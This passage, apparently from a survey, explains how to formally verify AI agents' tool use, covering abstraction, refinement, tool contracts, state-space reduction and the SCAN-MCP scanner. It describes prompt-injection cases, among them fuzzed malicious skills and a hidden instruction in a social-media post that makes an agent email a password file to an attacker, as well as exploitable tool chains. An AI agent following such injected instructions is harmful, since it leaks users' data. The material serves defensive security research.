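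An attacker can also search for inputs that ordinary testing rarely produces. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an AI personal assistant, with ten malicious skills from a public collection. OpenClaw followed the harmful instructions in only one of the original skills. After their fuzzer searched for variations, with at most 20 runs per skill, OpenClaw followed the harmful instructions in eight to ten of the skills, depending on the model.

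## How does abstraction shrink the problem, and what does it give up?

Testing can't rule out a failure in a call sequence that nobody ran, and a model checker can't visit 10¹⁹⁸ possible file contents one by one. Abstraction avoids both limits by replacing a detailed model of the agent with a simpler one that treats many states as a single state. If the analyst builds the simpler model correctly, a complete search of it can prove that the detailed model is safe. However, the analyst has to accept false alarms, and the proof depends on an accurate description of every tool.

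### Mapping many states to one

An *abstraction* is a function α that maps each state s of the detailed model, called a concrete state, to an abstract state α(s). Many concrete states usually share one abstract state. The table for the ledger agent already used an abstraction, since it recorded which files exist and left out their sizes, dates and owners.

The analyst then builds the abstract model by three rules:

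1. It starts in α(s₀), where s₀ is the concrete starting state.
2. A call leads from abstract state a to abstract state b if it leads from at least one concrete state in a to at least one in b.
3. An abstract state is bad if at least one concrete state in it is bad.

These rules make the abstract model an *over-approximation*, which allows everything the detailed model allows and possibly more. Suppose some calls take the detailed model through states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ, and sₖ is bad. The second rule ensures that each step has a matching abstract step, so the abstract model can go through α(s₀), α(s₁), …, α(sₖ). The third rule ensures that α(sₖ) is bad. Any violation in the detailed model therefore also appears in the abstract model, so if a complete search of the abstract model finds none, the detailed model has none.

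Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, proved for systems with clocks that if a requirement about everything the system might do holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the real system. A requirement that the agent *can* do something, such as finish its task, doesn't carry over, because the abstract model may contain a route that the real agent lacks.

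Extra routes also cause false alarms. If the abstract model goes from a to b and then to c, the first call may lead to one concrete state in b while the second call is possible only from another. A violation that depends on this mismatch exists only in the abstract model and is called a *spurious counterexample*.

### Trusted and untrusted files

Suppose an agent that updates a website has three tools and two files, both originally written by the developer.

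| Tool | Effect |
|---|---|
| `download_notes` | saves the text of a web page in `notes.txt` |
| `set_version` | copies a version number, such as 2.4.1, from `notes.txt` into a fixed place in `deploy.sh` |
| `run_deploy` | runs the script `deploy.sh` |

The agent must never run a command that the developer didn't write. If each of two files holds 100 printable characters, and one bit records whether the agent has broken the rule, there are 2 × 95²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10³⁹⁵ conceivable states.

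The analyst replaces each file's contents with a label, "trusted" if all the text comes from the developer and "untrusted" if any of it comes from outside. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conceivable states. In the abstract model, `download_notes` makes `notes.txt` untrusted, `set_version` makes `deploy.sh` untrusted if `notes.txt` is, and running an untrusted script can break the rule.

The search soon finds a violation in which the agent downloads the notes, sets the version and runs the script. This counterexample is spurious because `set_version` copies only digits and dots, so no command from the web page can get into `deploy.sh`. It appears because the label "untrusted" covers both scripts with an outside number and scripts with an outside command, although a real violation requires an outside command.

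To remove it, the analyst adds a third label, "outside number", for text that is the developer's except for a version number. There are now 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conceivable states, but the agent can reach only three of them.

| `notes.txt` | `deploy.sh` | How the agent gets there |
|---|---|---|
| trusted | trusted | start |
| untrusted | trusted | `download_notes` |
| untrusted | outside number | `download_notes`, then `set_version` |

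A full search tries three calls in each of the three states and finds no violation. Those nine steps cover every possible web page.

If a developer adds a tool that copies `notes.txt` over `deploy.sh`, the refined model contains a violation again. This one is real, so splitting the labels further can't remove it. The proof also covers only the rule about commands. A malicious page could still get the agent to deploy version 1.0, which may have a known security hole.

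### The refinement loop

The analyst in this example followed a procedure called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR:

1. Build a coarse abstract model.
2. Search it. If there is no violation, stop, because the detailed model is safe.
3. If there is a violation, check whether the same calls can cause it in the detailed model. If they can, stop and report it.
4. If they can't, split the abstract state that made the violation seem possible, then go back to step 2.

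Step 3 is harder than it looks for an agent's tools. Replaying the three calls with one harmless web page causes no damage, but another page might. To call the counterexample spurious, the analyst must show that no page can cause damage, which usually means reading the code of `set_version`. If a server's code is secret, a replay can confirm that a counterexample is a real violation, but a harmless replay isn't enough to dismiss the counterexample.

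For a finite model, the refinement loop always ends, because each round splits at least one abstract state and there are finitely many concrete states to separate. In the worst case, the loop separates all of them, and the abstraction no longer reduces the number of states. If the model includes text or numbers of unlimited size, the loop may never end.

Language models can already carry out this loop for ordinary code. In an example from *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026), an AI agent checked a function by replacing one of the functions it calls with an abstraction. The first three abstractions led to spurious counterexamples. The fourth revealed a real failure, which occurs when the input is the smallest number the variable can hold.

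How much abstraction saves depends on what the analyst leaves out. Kim and colleagues tried three abstractions on a simplified model of Estonian elections, whose "agents" are voters, an election authority and someone who coerces voters. The table compares the full model of a one-candidate election with the most effective abstraction.

| Voters | States in the full model | States after abstraction |
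|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 39 |
| 2 | 5,500 | 470 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 13 million | 58,000 |
| 5 | out of memory | 620,000 |
| 6 | out of memory | 6.3 million |
| 7 | out of memory | 64 million |

Each additional voter multiplies the number of states by about 50 in the full model and by 10 to 12 in the abstract one. Abstraction raised the limit from four voters to seven, but the number of states still grows exponentially. With two candidates, the abstract model also ran out of memory at seven voters. Another of the three abstractions did not reduce the number of states. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to choose automatically which variables to remove, and they recommend asking an expert on the system.

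### Letting the language model do anything

For agents, the analyst also has to simplify the language model, usually by pessimistically assuming that it might make any allowed call at any time. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the model as an adversary limited only by its tool-calling interface.

This abstraction is sound because the abstract model can do anything the real one can. The proof still holds if an attacker manipulates the model or the developer replaces it with a newer one. But it requires the surrounding program to intercept every call and block any that the analysis didn't allow.

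The drawback is extra branching, since every state now has an outgoing step for every possible call. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite approach. The checker prompts a particular language model with a description of each state and explores only the states to which the model's choices lead. With 40 independent yes/no tools, a model that always makes the same choice in the same state visits at most 41 states, compared with 1.1 trillion under the pessimistic assumption. But the result applies only to that model with that prompt, and only if its choice depends only on the current state, which isn't true of an agent with a long conversation in its context.

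Analysts can reduce the branching by simplifying the calls as well. Metere replaces each call with the capability it uses, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and uses one extra symbol for anything a skill hasn't declared. With ten declared capabilities, each call has 11 options, so eight calls give 11⁸ ≈ 214 million sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second needs under four minutes to check them all, but would need about 36 days for twelve calls.

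Metere uses this model to check that a skill never uses a capability it didn't declare. The check doesn't cover harmful combinations of declared capabilities, so a skill that declares both file reading and network access can pass and still send the salary file to a stranger.

### Tool contracts

A tool's code may be thousands of lines long, so an analyst usually replaces it with a *contract*. A STRIPS action's preconditions and effects form a simple contract. More general contracts replace the effects with a *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true after the call.

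The proof applies to the real agent only if the contract allows everything the real tool can do. Allowing behaviour the tool doesn't have only causes false alarms, but leaving out behaviour it does have makes the analysis unsound.

| Mistake in the contract | Possible result |
|---|---|
| omits a real precondition | false alarm |
| adds a precondition that the tool doesn't have | missed violation |
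| adds a possible effect that never occurs | false alarm |
| omits an effect that can occur | missed violation |

The analyst also has to decide how to treat anything a contract omits. If the contract for `export_report` omits the audit log, the analyst can assume that the tool leaves the log unchanged, but that is unsound if the tool sometimes switches the log off. Assuming that the tool might change anything its contract omits is sound, but it produces so many false alarms that the analysis is useless.

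Writing contracts for hundreds of tools takes a lot of work, so researchers have asked language models to do it. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested several models on 100 synthetic tools with known correct contracts. They scored the models' preconditions and effects with F1, which is 1 when a model lists every correct item and nothing else, and falls when it omits correct items or adds wrong ones.

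| Information given to the models | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Exactly correct contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| the above and the input/output schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| the above and short documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |

With more information, the models wrote almost perfect preconditions but scored worse on effects. Several wrote that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed an event's identifier. An analyst who computed the closure from such a contract could wrongly conclude that the agent can never change the events it finds.

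Records of real calls, which show the state before and after each call, helped a great deal. With documentation and records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects, and 77% of its contracts were exactly correct. Babu and Iyer used these contracts to choose which tool an agent sees at each step. The average success rate on 102 tasks was 98%, compared with 99% for the correct contracts.

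That is good enough for choosing tools but not for proving safety. The tasks test only the effects they need, while an attacker may look for one that no ordinary task uses. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that records of real calls may also miss rare behaviour. For example, months of records for `execute_command` might show it listing directories but never running a script that deletes a file.

A contract can also be syntactically valid but wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were valid 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark tested descriptions of starting states and goals, not tools. But a model checker will accept a valid description even if it is wrong, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

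In *Soteria*, a language model drafts the contracts and people check them by hand. They also go through the written policy clause by clause to make sure the formal rules cover every enforceable rule about changes to data. A wrong contract invalidates the proof, so while the agent runs, the system compares each result with the tool's postcondition and aborts if they don't match. But by then the tool has already run. The check also covers only what the tool returns, so a tool that returns the right answer but deletes a file without reporting it would pass.

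*ToolGate* (2026) describes a similar check. If the postcondition fails, the system leaves its record of the state unchanged and tries another tool. This could make the record inaccurate, since the failed call may already have sent an email or changed a file.

### Storing the same states compactly

Analysts can also keep every state but store the set more compactly. Unlike abstraction, this adds no behaviour to the model, so it causes no false alarms. Kim and colleagues also distinguish compact representation from methods that reduce the model.

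A *binary decision diagram* stores a set of states as a graph of yes/no questions. To check whether a state is in the set, a program starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each setting's value until it reaches "in" or "out". If two branches would continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once.

For example, 40 yes/no tools have about 550 billion states in which an even number of settings are on. The diagram needs only 79 question nodes to represent them, because each setting after the first needs just two nodes, one for when the number on so far is even and one for when it is odd.

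A model checker can compute the successors of all the states in a diagram at once. For the 40 independent tools, the states within k calls of the start are those with at most k settings on. The diagram for this set has at most 420 question nodes, so the checker can reach all 1.1 trillion states in 40 rounds.

The order of the questions can greatly affect the diagram's size. Suppose an agent can see 20 settings through both a browser and a terminal, and the two copies always agree. If the questions about each setting's two copies come one after the other, the diagram needs 60 nodes. If the questions about all the browser copies come first, the diagram has to keep track of every combination of the 20 answers and needs about three million nodes. Some sets need a huge diagram in any order.

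Bounded model checking uses SAT-based search, which doesn't store a set of states. The solver saves time by using each failed attempt to rule out others. If it derives that the agent can't have sent a payment without an approval code, it can discard every combination that includes a payment but no code, whatever the other 38 settings are.

Decision diagrams and solvers don't remove the worst case, because reachability is PSPACE-complete however a program stores the states. They also can't correct a contract that omits an effect. But they work well with abstraction. An analyst can first reduce each file to a few labels, then use a decision diagram or a solver for the remaining combinations.

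### Checking groups of tools separately

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits a system into parts and checks each against a stated interface. Each part has an *assumption* about what the other parts do and a *guarantee* that it provides in return. The simplest form has two checks:

1. Part 1 provides guarantee G, as long as assumption A holds.
2. Part 2 ensures that A holds, whatever part 1 does.

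If both succeed, the combined system satisfies G. The assumption is needed because two parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together, as Spera proved.

For the ledger agent, the first check shows that `execute_command` won't delete `ledger.txt` as long as the directory never contains a script that deletes files. The second check fails because `write_file` can break that condition by creating `clean.sh`. The analyst has found the problem without searching the combined states. The developer could fix it by making `write_file` save only in a folder that `execute_command` can't access, and then both checks would pass.

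Checking groups of tools separately can save a lot of time. Suppose 40 tools, each with two possible states, form two groups of 20, and each group depends on three yes/no settings in the other. Each check covers at most 2²⁰ × 2³ ≈ 8.4 million states. At a million states a second, the two checks together take about 17 seconds, compared with about 13 days for checking all 40 tools at once.

If two groups rely on each other, the analyst must avoid a circular argument. One safe method is to check each group's guarantee at every call, assuming only that the other group's guarantee has held up to the previous call. The first violation would then have to occur in a group whose assumptions still held, and the check on that group has already ruled this out.

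Finding an assumption that is strong enough for the first check and weak enough for the second is hard. The assumption must also cover every connection between the groups, including the language model's context. An agent that gets a password from one group can give it to a tool in another, even if the two servers share no files. If the groups interact heavily, the interface may have to include almost everything, which would eliminate the saving.

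*Soteria* uses a related method for plans. To handle a request to cancel a reservation and refund the customer, it combines a ready-made cancellation plan with a refund plan. The checker treats each plan as a single tool with a contract, so it doesn't have to examine the plan's internal steps again.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies assumptions and guarantees to a running agent. In one example, the agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies the correct limit. The system checks this contract against the calls made so far, rather than splitting a tool registry into groups and checking them in advance.

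*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and Alqasimi, 2026) comes closer to that kind of division, but for conventional software such as operating systems and compilers. AI agents write a specification for each function, and a model checker uses the specifications in place of the functions' code. When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, the agents revise the specifications.

### What researchers have tried on agents

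*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest demonstrations of abstraction for an agent's tools. The paper describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In its example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent reveals the reason when it emails a colleague to move the meeting.

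The formal model replaces the text of events and emails with labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness. The tool Alloy searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. When the model has no rules, Alloy quickly finds private data leaking into an email. With rules that block such data or require the user's confirmation, it finds no leak, and the agent can still reschedule meetings and notify people. The result covers a model of three tools and depends on correct labels. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP servers supply the labels, which would require a way to decide which servers to trust.

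Other methods have less support.

| Method | Evidence on AI agents |
|---|---|
| labels instead of data | Doshi and colleagues checked a model of three calendar tools |
| a language model that can make any allowed call | Metere demonstrated the method on a sample skill |
| tool contracts | *Soteria* used them in 207 tasks; Babu and Iyer tested 100 synthetic tools |
| separate checks of parts of a plan | *Soteria* used contracts for ready-made plans |
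| assume-guarantee checks between agents | Dantas and colleagues list this as future work |
| automatic refinement | Dantas and colleagues list this as future work |

No run in the *Soteria* experiments broke a formal rule, but the advance proofs may still have been incomplete. When the system can't fully verify a plan, it uses the best partly verified one, and a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule.

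Zhu and Wang proved part of what automatic refinement would need. To decide whether a running agent may change its plan, their system over-approximates what the agent might do next. If it finds a violation that may be spurious, it returns "Indeterminate" and blocks the change. They proved that a more precise sound abstraction can turn an "Indeterminate" result into a proof of safety and never undoes an earlier proof, because it allows only behaviour that the coarser one allowed. The model they explored has 340 states.

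For longer plans, Dantas and colleagues suggest starting with a model that omits low-risk calls, such as read-only queries, and adding detail whenever a counterexample turns out to be spurious. But a call that changes nothing outside the agent can still matter. Suppose the agent must not send email after reading the salary file. A model without the reading step would miss every violation, and refinement would never start because there would be no counterexample. A sound first model would merge the states "has read the file" and "hasn't read it". It would then flag every email as a possible violation, and the first refinement would have to separate the two states again.

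## How does pruning cut the search, and what does it miss?

*Pruning* leaves some states or call sequences out of the search. Like compact storage, it causes no false alarms of its own, but a skipped sequence may contain the only violation. Some pruning methods are proven to avoid this, provided certain conditions hold. Others are heuristics that skip whatever looks unpromising. Godefroid (1996) writes in *On the Costs and Benefits of using Partial-Order Methods* that such heuristics "can detect errors but cannot prove the absence of errors".

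### One order for all independent calls

Suppose an agent has one tool to publish a page, one to close an account and one to switch off a backup. If it calls each once, there are 3! = 6 possible orders, and all six end in the same state. A full search visits eight states. *Partial-order reduction* follows only one order and visits four. With 40 such tools, it visits 41 states instead of 1.1 trillion.

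This works only if the calls are *independent*. Godefroid's definition has two conditions, which must hold in every state the agent can reach:

1. Neither call can make the other possible or impossible.
2. If both calls are possible, both orders lead to the same state.

Writing `clean.sh` and running it fail the second condition, because only one of the two orders deletes the ledger. Pruning therefore removes none of the ledger agent's three states. Two tools that send messages through the same service can fail the first condition. If the daily quota has one message left, whichever call runs first uses it up and blocks the other, even if the tools have nothing else in common.

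Checking both conditions in every state would require the full search that pruning is meant to avoid, so analysts use stricter tests that they can apply to the code. For example, two calls are independent if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. The state also has to exclude the model's context, because the context records the order of the calls.

MCP tool definitions don't show which calls are independent, but two recent projects try to find out in order to make agents faster. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts an agent's likely next calls early, in isolated copies of its files. It records what each call depended on and changed, and accepts the result only if it is still valid in the original order. This made an agent 1.31 times as fast on 100 programming tasks. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) describes how to infer from an agent's past runs which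 actions must come before others and which merely happened to. Both methods rely on evidence from particular runs, but a safety proof needs independence in every reachable state. Calls that commute in every recorded run may still conflict in a state those runs never reached, such as when a shared quota runs out.

### When one order is not enough

A search that follows only one order of independent calls reaches the same final state but skips many intermediate states. In Zhu and Wang's deployment example, three calls select a version, record its review and send traffic to it. They are independent if each sets only its own yes/no fact. A reduced search might run them in that order and so miss the bad state, in which customers reach an unreviewed version.

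To prevent this, the search must also try the different orders of any calls that can affect the requirement. Here all three calls can affect it, so the search visits all eight states and the reduction saves nothing. The reduction still helps if the agent has 37 other independent tools. The search can call those in one fixed order and then try every order of the three that matter, visiting 45 states instead of 1.1 trillion.

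Loops cause another problem. Suppose the ledger agent also has a `get_time` tool, which changes nothing and is independent of every other call. A naive reduction could try only `get_time` in the starting state, return to the same state and stop. It would report no violation because it had postponed the two harmful calls forever. The search therefore needs a rule that every postponed call is eventually tried. Herbreteau, Larroze-Jardiné and Walukiewicz leave loops out of their analysis in *Partial-Order Reduction Is Hard* because loops complicate the algorithms substantially, but an agent that can repeat any call has loops throughout its state space.

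A call that never returns can hide a failure too. If one subtask hangs and another deletes the ledger, an analysis that only runs the hanging one first never reaches the deletion. *Reduction for Structured Concurrent Programs* (Gangamreddypalli, Enea and Qadeer, 2026) replaces the parallel execution of procedures with a fixed order, and requires any procedure that the proof moves earlier to finish when it runs alone.

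Even specialists can get such conditions wrong. In *The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction*, Neele, Valmari and Willemse (2019) gave a counterexample to an early correctness proof for stubborn sets, one of the oldest forms of partial-order reduction, and corrected the proof. The flaw had little practical effect because existing programs used a more cautious version of the theory.

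### How much the reduction saves

Godefroid tested partial-order reduction on four communication protocols.

| Protocol | States, full search | States, reduced search | Seconds, full | Seconds, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer | 446,982 | 249,994 | 478 | 685 |
| Mutual exclusion | 38,181 | 17,984 | 25 | 26 |
| Abracadabra | 149,816 | 27,781 | 494 | 156 |
| Data transfer | 251,409 | 9,904 | 200 | 12 |

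The reduced search for the file transfer protocol was slower, because choosing which calls to skip took longer than running them would have. The method can also save memory by recording which calls earlier branches have covered, so that the search reaches most states only once and can discard them afterwards. This way, Godefroid checked the mutual exclusion protocol in about the same time while storing no more than 150 states at once.

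Pelánek (2005), in *On-the-fly State Space Reductions*, tried the method on a wider range of models. On 14 of them, the reduced search visited between 4.2% and 99.9% of the states, a range that excludes models on which the method had no effect. Pelánek concludes that no such reduction "works really universally".

The saving disappears when calls conflict. If eight parallel subtasks each write to the same status field, standard partial-order reduction treats the writes as conflicting and tries all 8! = 40,320 orders. If no tool ever reads the field, the order doesn't matter, and a coarser method that distinguishes orders only by which write each read gets its value from needs to try just one. But if each subtask reads a shared list and adds an entry to it, both methods need all 40,320. Zhang, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) give general versions of both examples in *Quantifying the Advantage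 of Coarser DPOR*. They also found that the coarser method does more work per order. It was 16.4 times as fast as the standard method on one program, but the standard method was 7.8 times as fast on another.

Herbreteau and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always build a reduced model whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest possible. This holds even for loop-free programs that can only write values and wait for them.

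### Interchangeable tools

Now suppose that 40 tools each switch off one of 40 identical backups, and at least one backup must stay on. Only the number of backups that are off matters, so the analyst needs to check only 41 states instead of 1.1 trillion. With three tools and three backups, there are four states instead of eight.

This is *symmetry reduction*, which groups states that differ only by a swap of interchangeable parts into an *orbit* and searches one state from each. *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries* (2010) gives the theorem that checking this smaller model produces the same answer as checking the full one. The swaps must leave both the system and the requirement unchanged, as *Model Repair via Symmetry* (2022) also explains. If the requirement is that the payroll backup must stay on, the analyst can't swap that backup with the others. The remaining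 39 are still interchangeable, so the search visits 2 × 40 = 80 states.

Rearranging n interchangeable parts produces at most n! equivalent states, so treating those states as one could shrink a search over seven identical agents by a factor of at most 5,040. Savings on actual models are smaller. On the six models that Pelánek reports, the reduced search visited between 8% and 50% of the states.

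The program also has to recognise when two states belong to the same orbit. For identical backups, it can sort their settings and compare the results. In general, recognising a shared orbit is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Programs can find symmetries automatically only in special cases, so analysts usually have to mark them.

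Two MCP tools with the same name and schema aren't necessarily symmetric, since two tools named `search` may search different data. Symmetry is probably easier to establish between the arguments to a single tool. If an agent can close any of 100 customer accounts and the requirement limits only how many it closes, the analyst can track just the number closed, which takes 101 states instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

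### Tools that cannot affect the property

Suppose the ledger agent gets 38 more tools, each with its own yes/no setting unrelated to the ledger. The full model then has 3 × 2³⁸ states, or about 825 billion. An analyst who cares only about the ledger can work backwards from its deletion. `execute_command` can delete the ledger and reads scripts, and `write_file` can create those scripts. If no other tool changes anything that these two read, the analyst can drop the 38 added tools and search only three states.

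This method is called *slicing*, or *cone-of-influence reduction*. It is valid only if the analyst keeps every tool that can affect the requirement, directly or through other tools. If one of the 38 tools saves email attachments in the same directory, it can create scripts too. A developer who removed `write_file` from the agent and left the attachment tool out of the analysis would get a false proof that the ledger is safe.

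The analyst has to follow conditions as well as data. In the earlier example, `export_customers` works only after `stop_logging` has turned off the audit log, although no data passes between them. *Towards Evaluating Size Reduction Techniques for Software Model Checking* (2017) distinguishes backward slicing, which keeps everything crucial to the question, from thin slicing, which follows only the data and produces smaller programs. A thin slice would omit `stop_logging`, so the search would miss the violation if the model still required the log to be off. If the analyst dropped that requirement, the search would find the export but might report false alarms.

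Pelánek found that how well slicing and similar simplifications work depends heavily on who built the model. Experts leave out irrelevant detail from the start, so their models shrink little, while automatically generated models should shrink more. For example, many of Alibaba Cloud's automatically generated tools are probably irrelevant to any single requirement.

General-purpose tools make slicing less effective. If `execute_command` can read any file on the computer, slicing has to keep every tool that writes a file. For a requirement about leaks, even tools that share no files are connected, because one tool's output can reach another through the model's context.

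### How SCAN-MCP prunes tool chains

All three methods need an accurate account of what each tool reads and changes. Zha and colleagues avoid this requirement with SCAN-MCP, which uses a language model to judge which tools could affect one another. The system searches for chains that an attacker could exploit, but it can't prove that a server is safe.

SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then summarises what the tool does and lists its *sources*, such as user input, and its *sinks*, which are potentially harmful operations such as running a command. For every ordered pair of tools A and B, the model uses their names and summaries to decide whether something that A produces or changes could flow into B, which Zha and colleagues call *dataflow*, and whether A could satisfy a condition that B needs in order to run, which they call *enablement*. These relations are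 the edges of a graph whose nodes are the tools.

Six rules, which they call gates, decide which chains survive:

1. The graph keeps an edge from A to B only if the answer to at least one question is yes.
2. A chain must start with a tool that takes in untrusted input.
3. It must end with a tool whose sink can affect the server or expose it to the network.
4. Every tool must have an edge to the next, and no tool may appear twice.
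5. At least one edge must be a dataflow edge.
6. The chain may have at most three edges, and therefore at most four tools.

`write_file` followed by `execute_command` passes all six. The attacker supplies the text, `write_file` saves it in a script, and the chain ends with a shell command that runs the script.

On a server with 22 tools, the limit on length and the ban on repeats leave at most 462 + 9,240 + 175,560 = 185,262 chains. Without the length limit, there would be about 3 × 10²¹. The edge decisions then remove most of the remaining chains. On 100 sampled servers, 7,785 of the 9,871 recorded decisions (78.87%) were rejections. Repeated decisions about the same pair count separately, so the share of distinct pairs rejected may differ. If the 22-tool server's edges were rejected at random at this rate, about 1,700 of its 175,560 four-tool chains would remain.

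Each gate can also discard a real problem. `stop_logging` followed by `export_customers` fails the fifth gate if the only relation is enablement. A chain that needs `write_file` twice fails the fourth. Sending customers to an unreviewed version of a program needs no attacker, so it may fail the second. The first gate is risky because the model doesn't see the tools' code when it judges a pair. If the summaries omit a dependency, it is lost at that gate, and the analyst gets no sign that the pair needs another look. In refinement, a spurious counterexample shows where the abstract model needs more detail.

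The length limit probably excludes some real chains as well. Across all 10,121 servers, 40.5% of the reported chains had two tools, 33.7% had three and 25.8% had four. Nobody has confirmed most of these reports, but the shares fall slowly enough with length to suggest that longer chains exist. Wu and colleagues' backward search, like the third gate, misses chains that don't end in a listed operation.

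### What the filters lost

For each remaining candidate, the language model generates an attack and a description of its expected effect. On the 100 sampled servers, this produced 150 reports, 130 about single tools and 20 about tool chains. Analysts tried each attack in an isolated virtual machine and confirmed 124 (82.67%), including 19 of the 20 chains. Some of the other 26 may also be real, because a report counted as unconfirmed if the analysts lacked a login or service needed for the attack.

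In a follow-up test, the analysts ran only the last tool of each of the 19 confirmed chains. The stated effect never occurred, which supports the claim that these attacks depend on the earlier calls.

Zha and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Reports | Confirmed | Confirmed tool chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete system | 150 | 124 | 19 |
| without evidence filters | 519 | 168 | 27 |
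| without code slicing | 215 | 46 | 0 |
| without the graph of tools | 130 | 105 | 0 |

The evidence filters require the language model to cite code for each source and sink, and they check for known patterns such as file operations. Without the filters, the system found all 124 of the original vulnerabilities and 44 more, of which 36 involved single tools and eight were chains. The filters had therefore discarded about a quarter of the vulnerabilities that analysts could confirm. They also removed 325 reports that led to nothing, so finding the extra 44 would have meant testing 369 more reports, or about eight for each vulnerability.

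The true loss is probably larger, because both versions kept the six gates, so any chain that a gate discards is missing from both the 168 and the 124. Zha and colleagues reviewed the edges that the system kept and found 98.39% of them correct, but they give no matching figure for the edges it rejected. The complete system also missed 43 single-tool vulnerabilities that Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard found, and 44 that SCAN-MCP's own main language model found when it read the raw code without the rest of the system. Some of these may be among those the evidence filters discarded.

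Slicing the code, so that the language model reads only the function behind a tool and the local functions it calls, helped the system confirm more findings. Without this step, confirmed findings fell from 124 to 46 and the system reported no chains.

Researchers need a set of known vulnerabilities to measure what a scanner misses. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) used 32 confirmed cases to test a scanner that follows data through one tool at a time, and it found 30 (93.8%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. Zha and colleagues suggest building a similar test set from artificial examples. It could include tool chains, but it would test scanners only on the kinds of chain that somebody had thought to include.

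### Larger registries and multiple servers

Judging pairs is fast and cheap on a small server. Using ten parallel threads on a server with 22 tools, Zha and colleagues measured 0.44 seconds and $0.00041 per pair. They didn't test the method on a registry as large as Alibaba Cloud's, so the last three rows of this table are extrapolations from those rates.

| Tools | Ordered pairs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
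| 22 | 462 | 3.4 minutes | $0.19 |
| 120 | 14,280 | 1.7 hours | $6 |
| 921 | 847,320 | 4.3 days | about $350 |
| 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 1.4 years | about $41,000 |

A company could easily afford to judge the pairs of tools in a 921-tool registry, but scoring the chains might cost far more. Scoring one chain was measured at 1.23 seconds and $0.0015, and there are about 715 billion ordered sequences of four different tools. If 21% of the edges survived, as in the sample, and they were spread randomly, about 6.7 billion sequences would still be connected. Scoring them all would take about 263 years and cost about $10 million. If only 1% of the edges survived, about 715,000 sequences would remain, and scoring them would take ten days and cost about $1,100. The other gates would reduce both estimates by an unknown amount. A large registry contains many unrelated tools, so the share of surviving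 edges is probably lower than on a small server, but nobody has measured it.

The accuracy figures don't cover large servers either. Servers with 50 or more tools produced about 2,600 of the tool-chain reports (30.9%), but none of the 20 reports that the analysts tested. The language model may judge pairs less accurately when a server has hundreds of similar tools, but the analysts' sample can't be used to check this.

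SCAN-MCP also leaves out every chain that crosses from one server to another. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that can use such a chain. A user asks an agent for recent social media posts on a topic, and one of the posts contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, reads a local file that contains passwords for other services and emails it to the attacker. The chain has only three tools, which is short enough for SCAN-MCP, but SCAN-MCP would miss it if the tools were on different servers. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers. They found 1,062 tools that could serve as a step in such an attack, and 27.2% of the servers had at least one.

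Analysing each server separately skips a larger share of tool pairs as the number of servers grows. For an agent connected to both GitHub's server and Playwright's, 5,278 of the 14,280 ordered pairs (37%) combine tools from different servers. With ten servers of nine tools each, 7,290 of the 8,010 ordered pairs (91%) do.

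## What can replace checking everything in advance?

Abstraction and pruning are both ways to predict what an agent with a given registry could do. A developer can avoid much of that prediction by giving the agent fewer options, or by checking each call just before it runs. But an agent with fewer options can usually do fewer tasks, and checking one call reveals little about the calls that follow.

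### Fewer tools for each task

Suppose a registry has 100 tools and a task needs only eight of them. Giving the agent only those eight reduces the number of possible four-call sequences, ignoring arguments, from 100⁴ = 100,000,000 to 8⁴ = 4,096, a factor of about 24,000. At 28,800 agent runs a day, a tester could try each of the 4,096 sequences once in under three and a half hours, while trying all 100,000,000 would take nine and a half years. If each tool makes an independent yes/no change, going from 100 tools to eight also reduces the number of reachable states from about 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 256.

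These figures hold only if the program around the model rejects calls to the other 92 tools. Hiding their definitions isn't enough, because a model can write a call to a tool that isn't on its list. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's calls against formal rules. In customer-service tests, the program stopped 551 calls that didn't fit the agent's tool interface. Nearly all came from telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own device.

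The count is also too low if the agent can load more tools during the task. If the program searches the registry before each call and shows the model the eight best matches, all 100 million sequences are possible again. Li and colleagues report that Alibaba Cloud's gateway had the right tool among its top 15 results 98% of the time. A fixed list of 15 tools allows 50,625 four-call sequences, while a new search of the gateway's 3,000 tools before every call allows 81 trillion.

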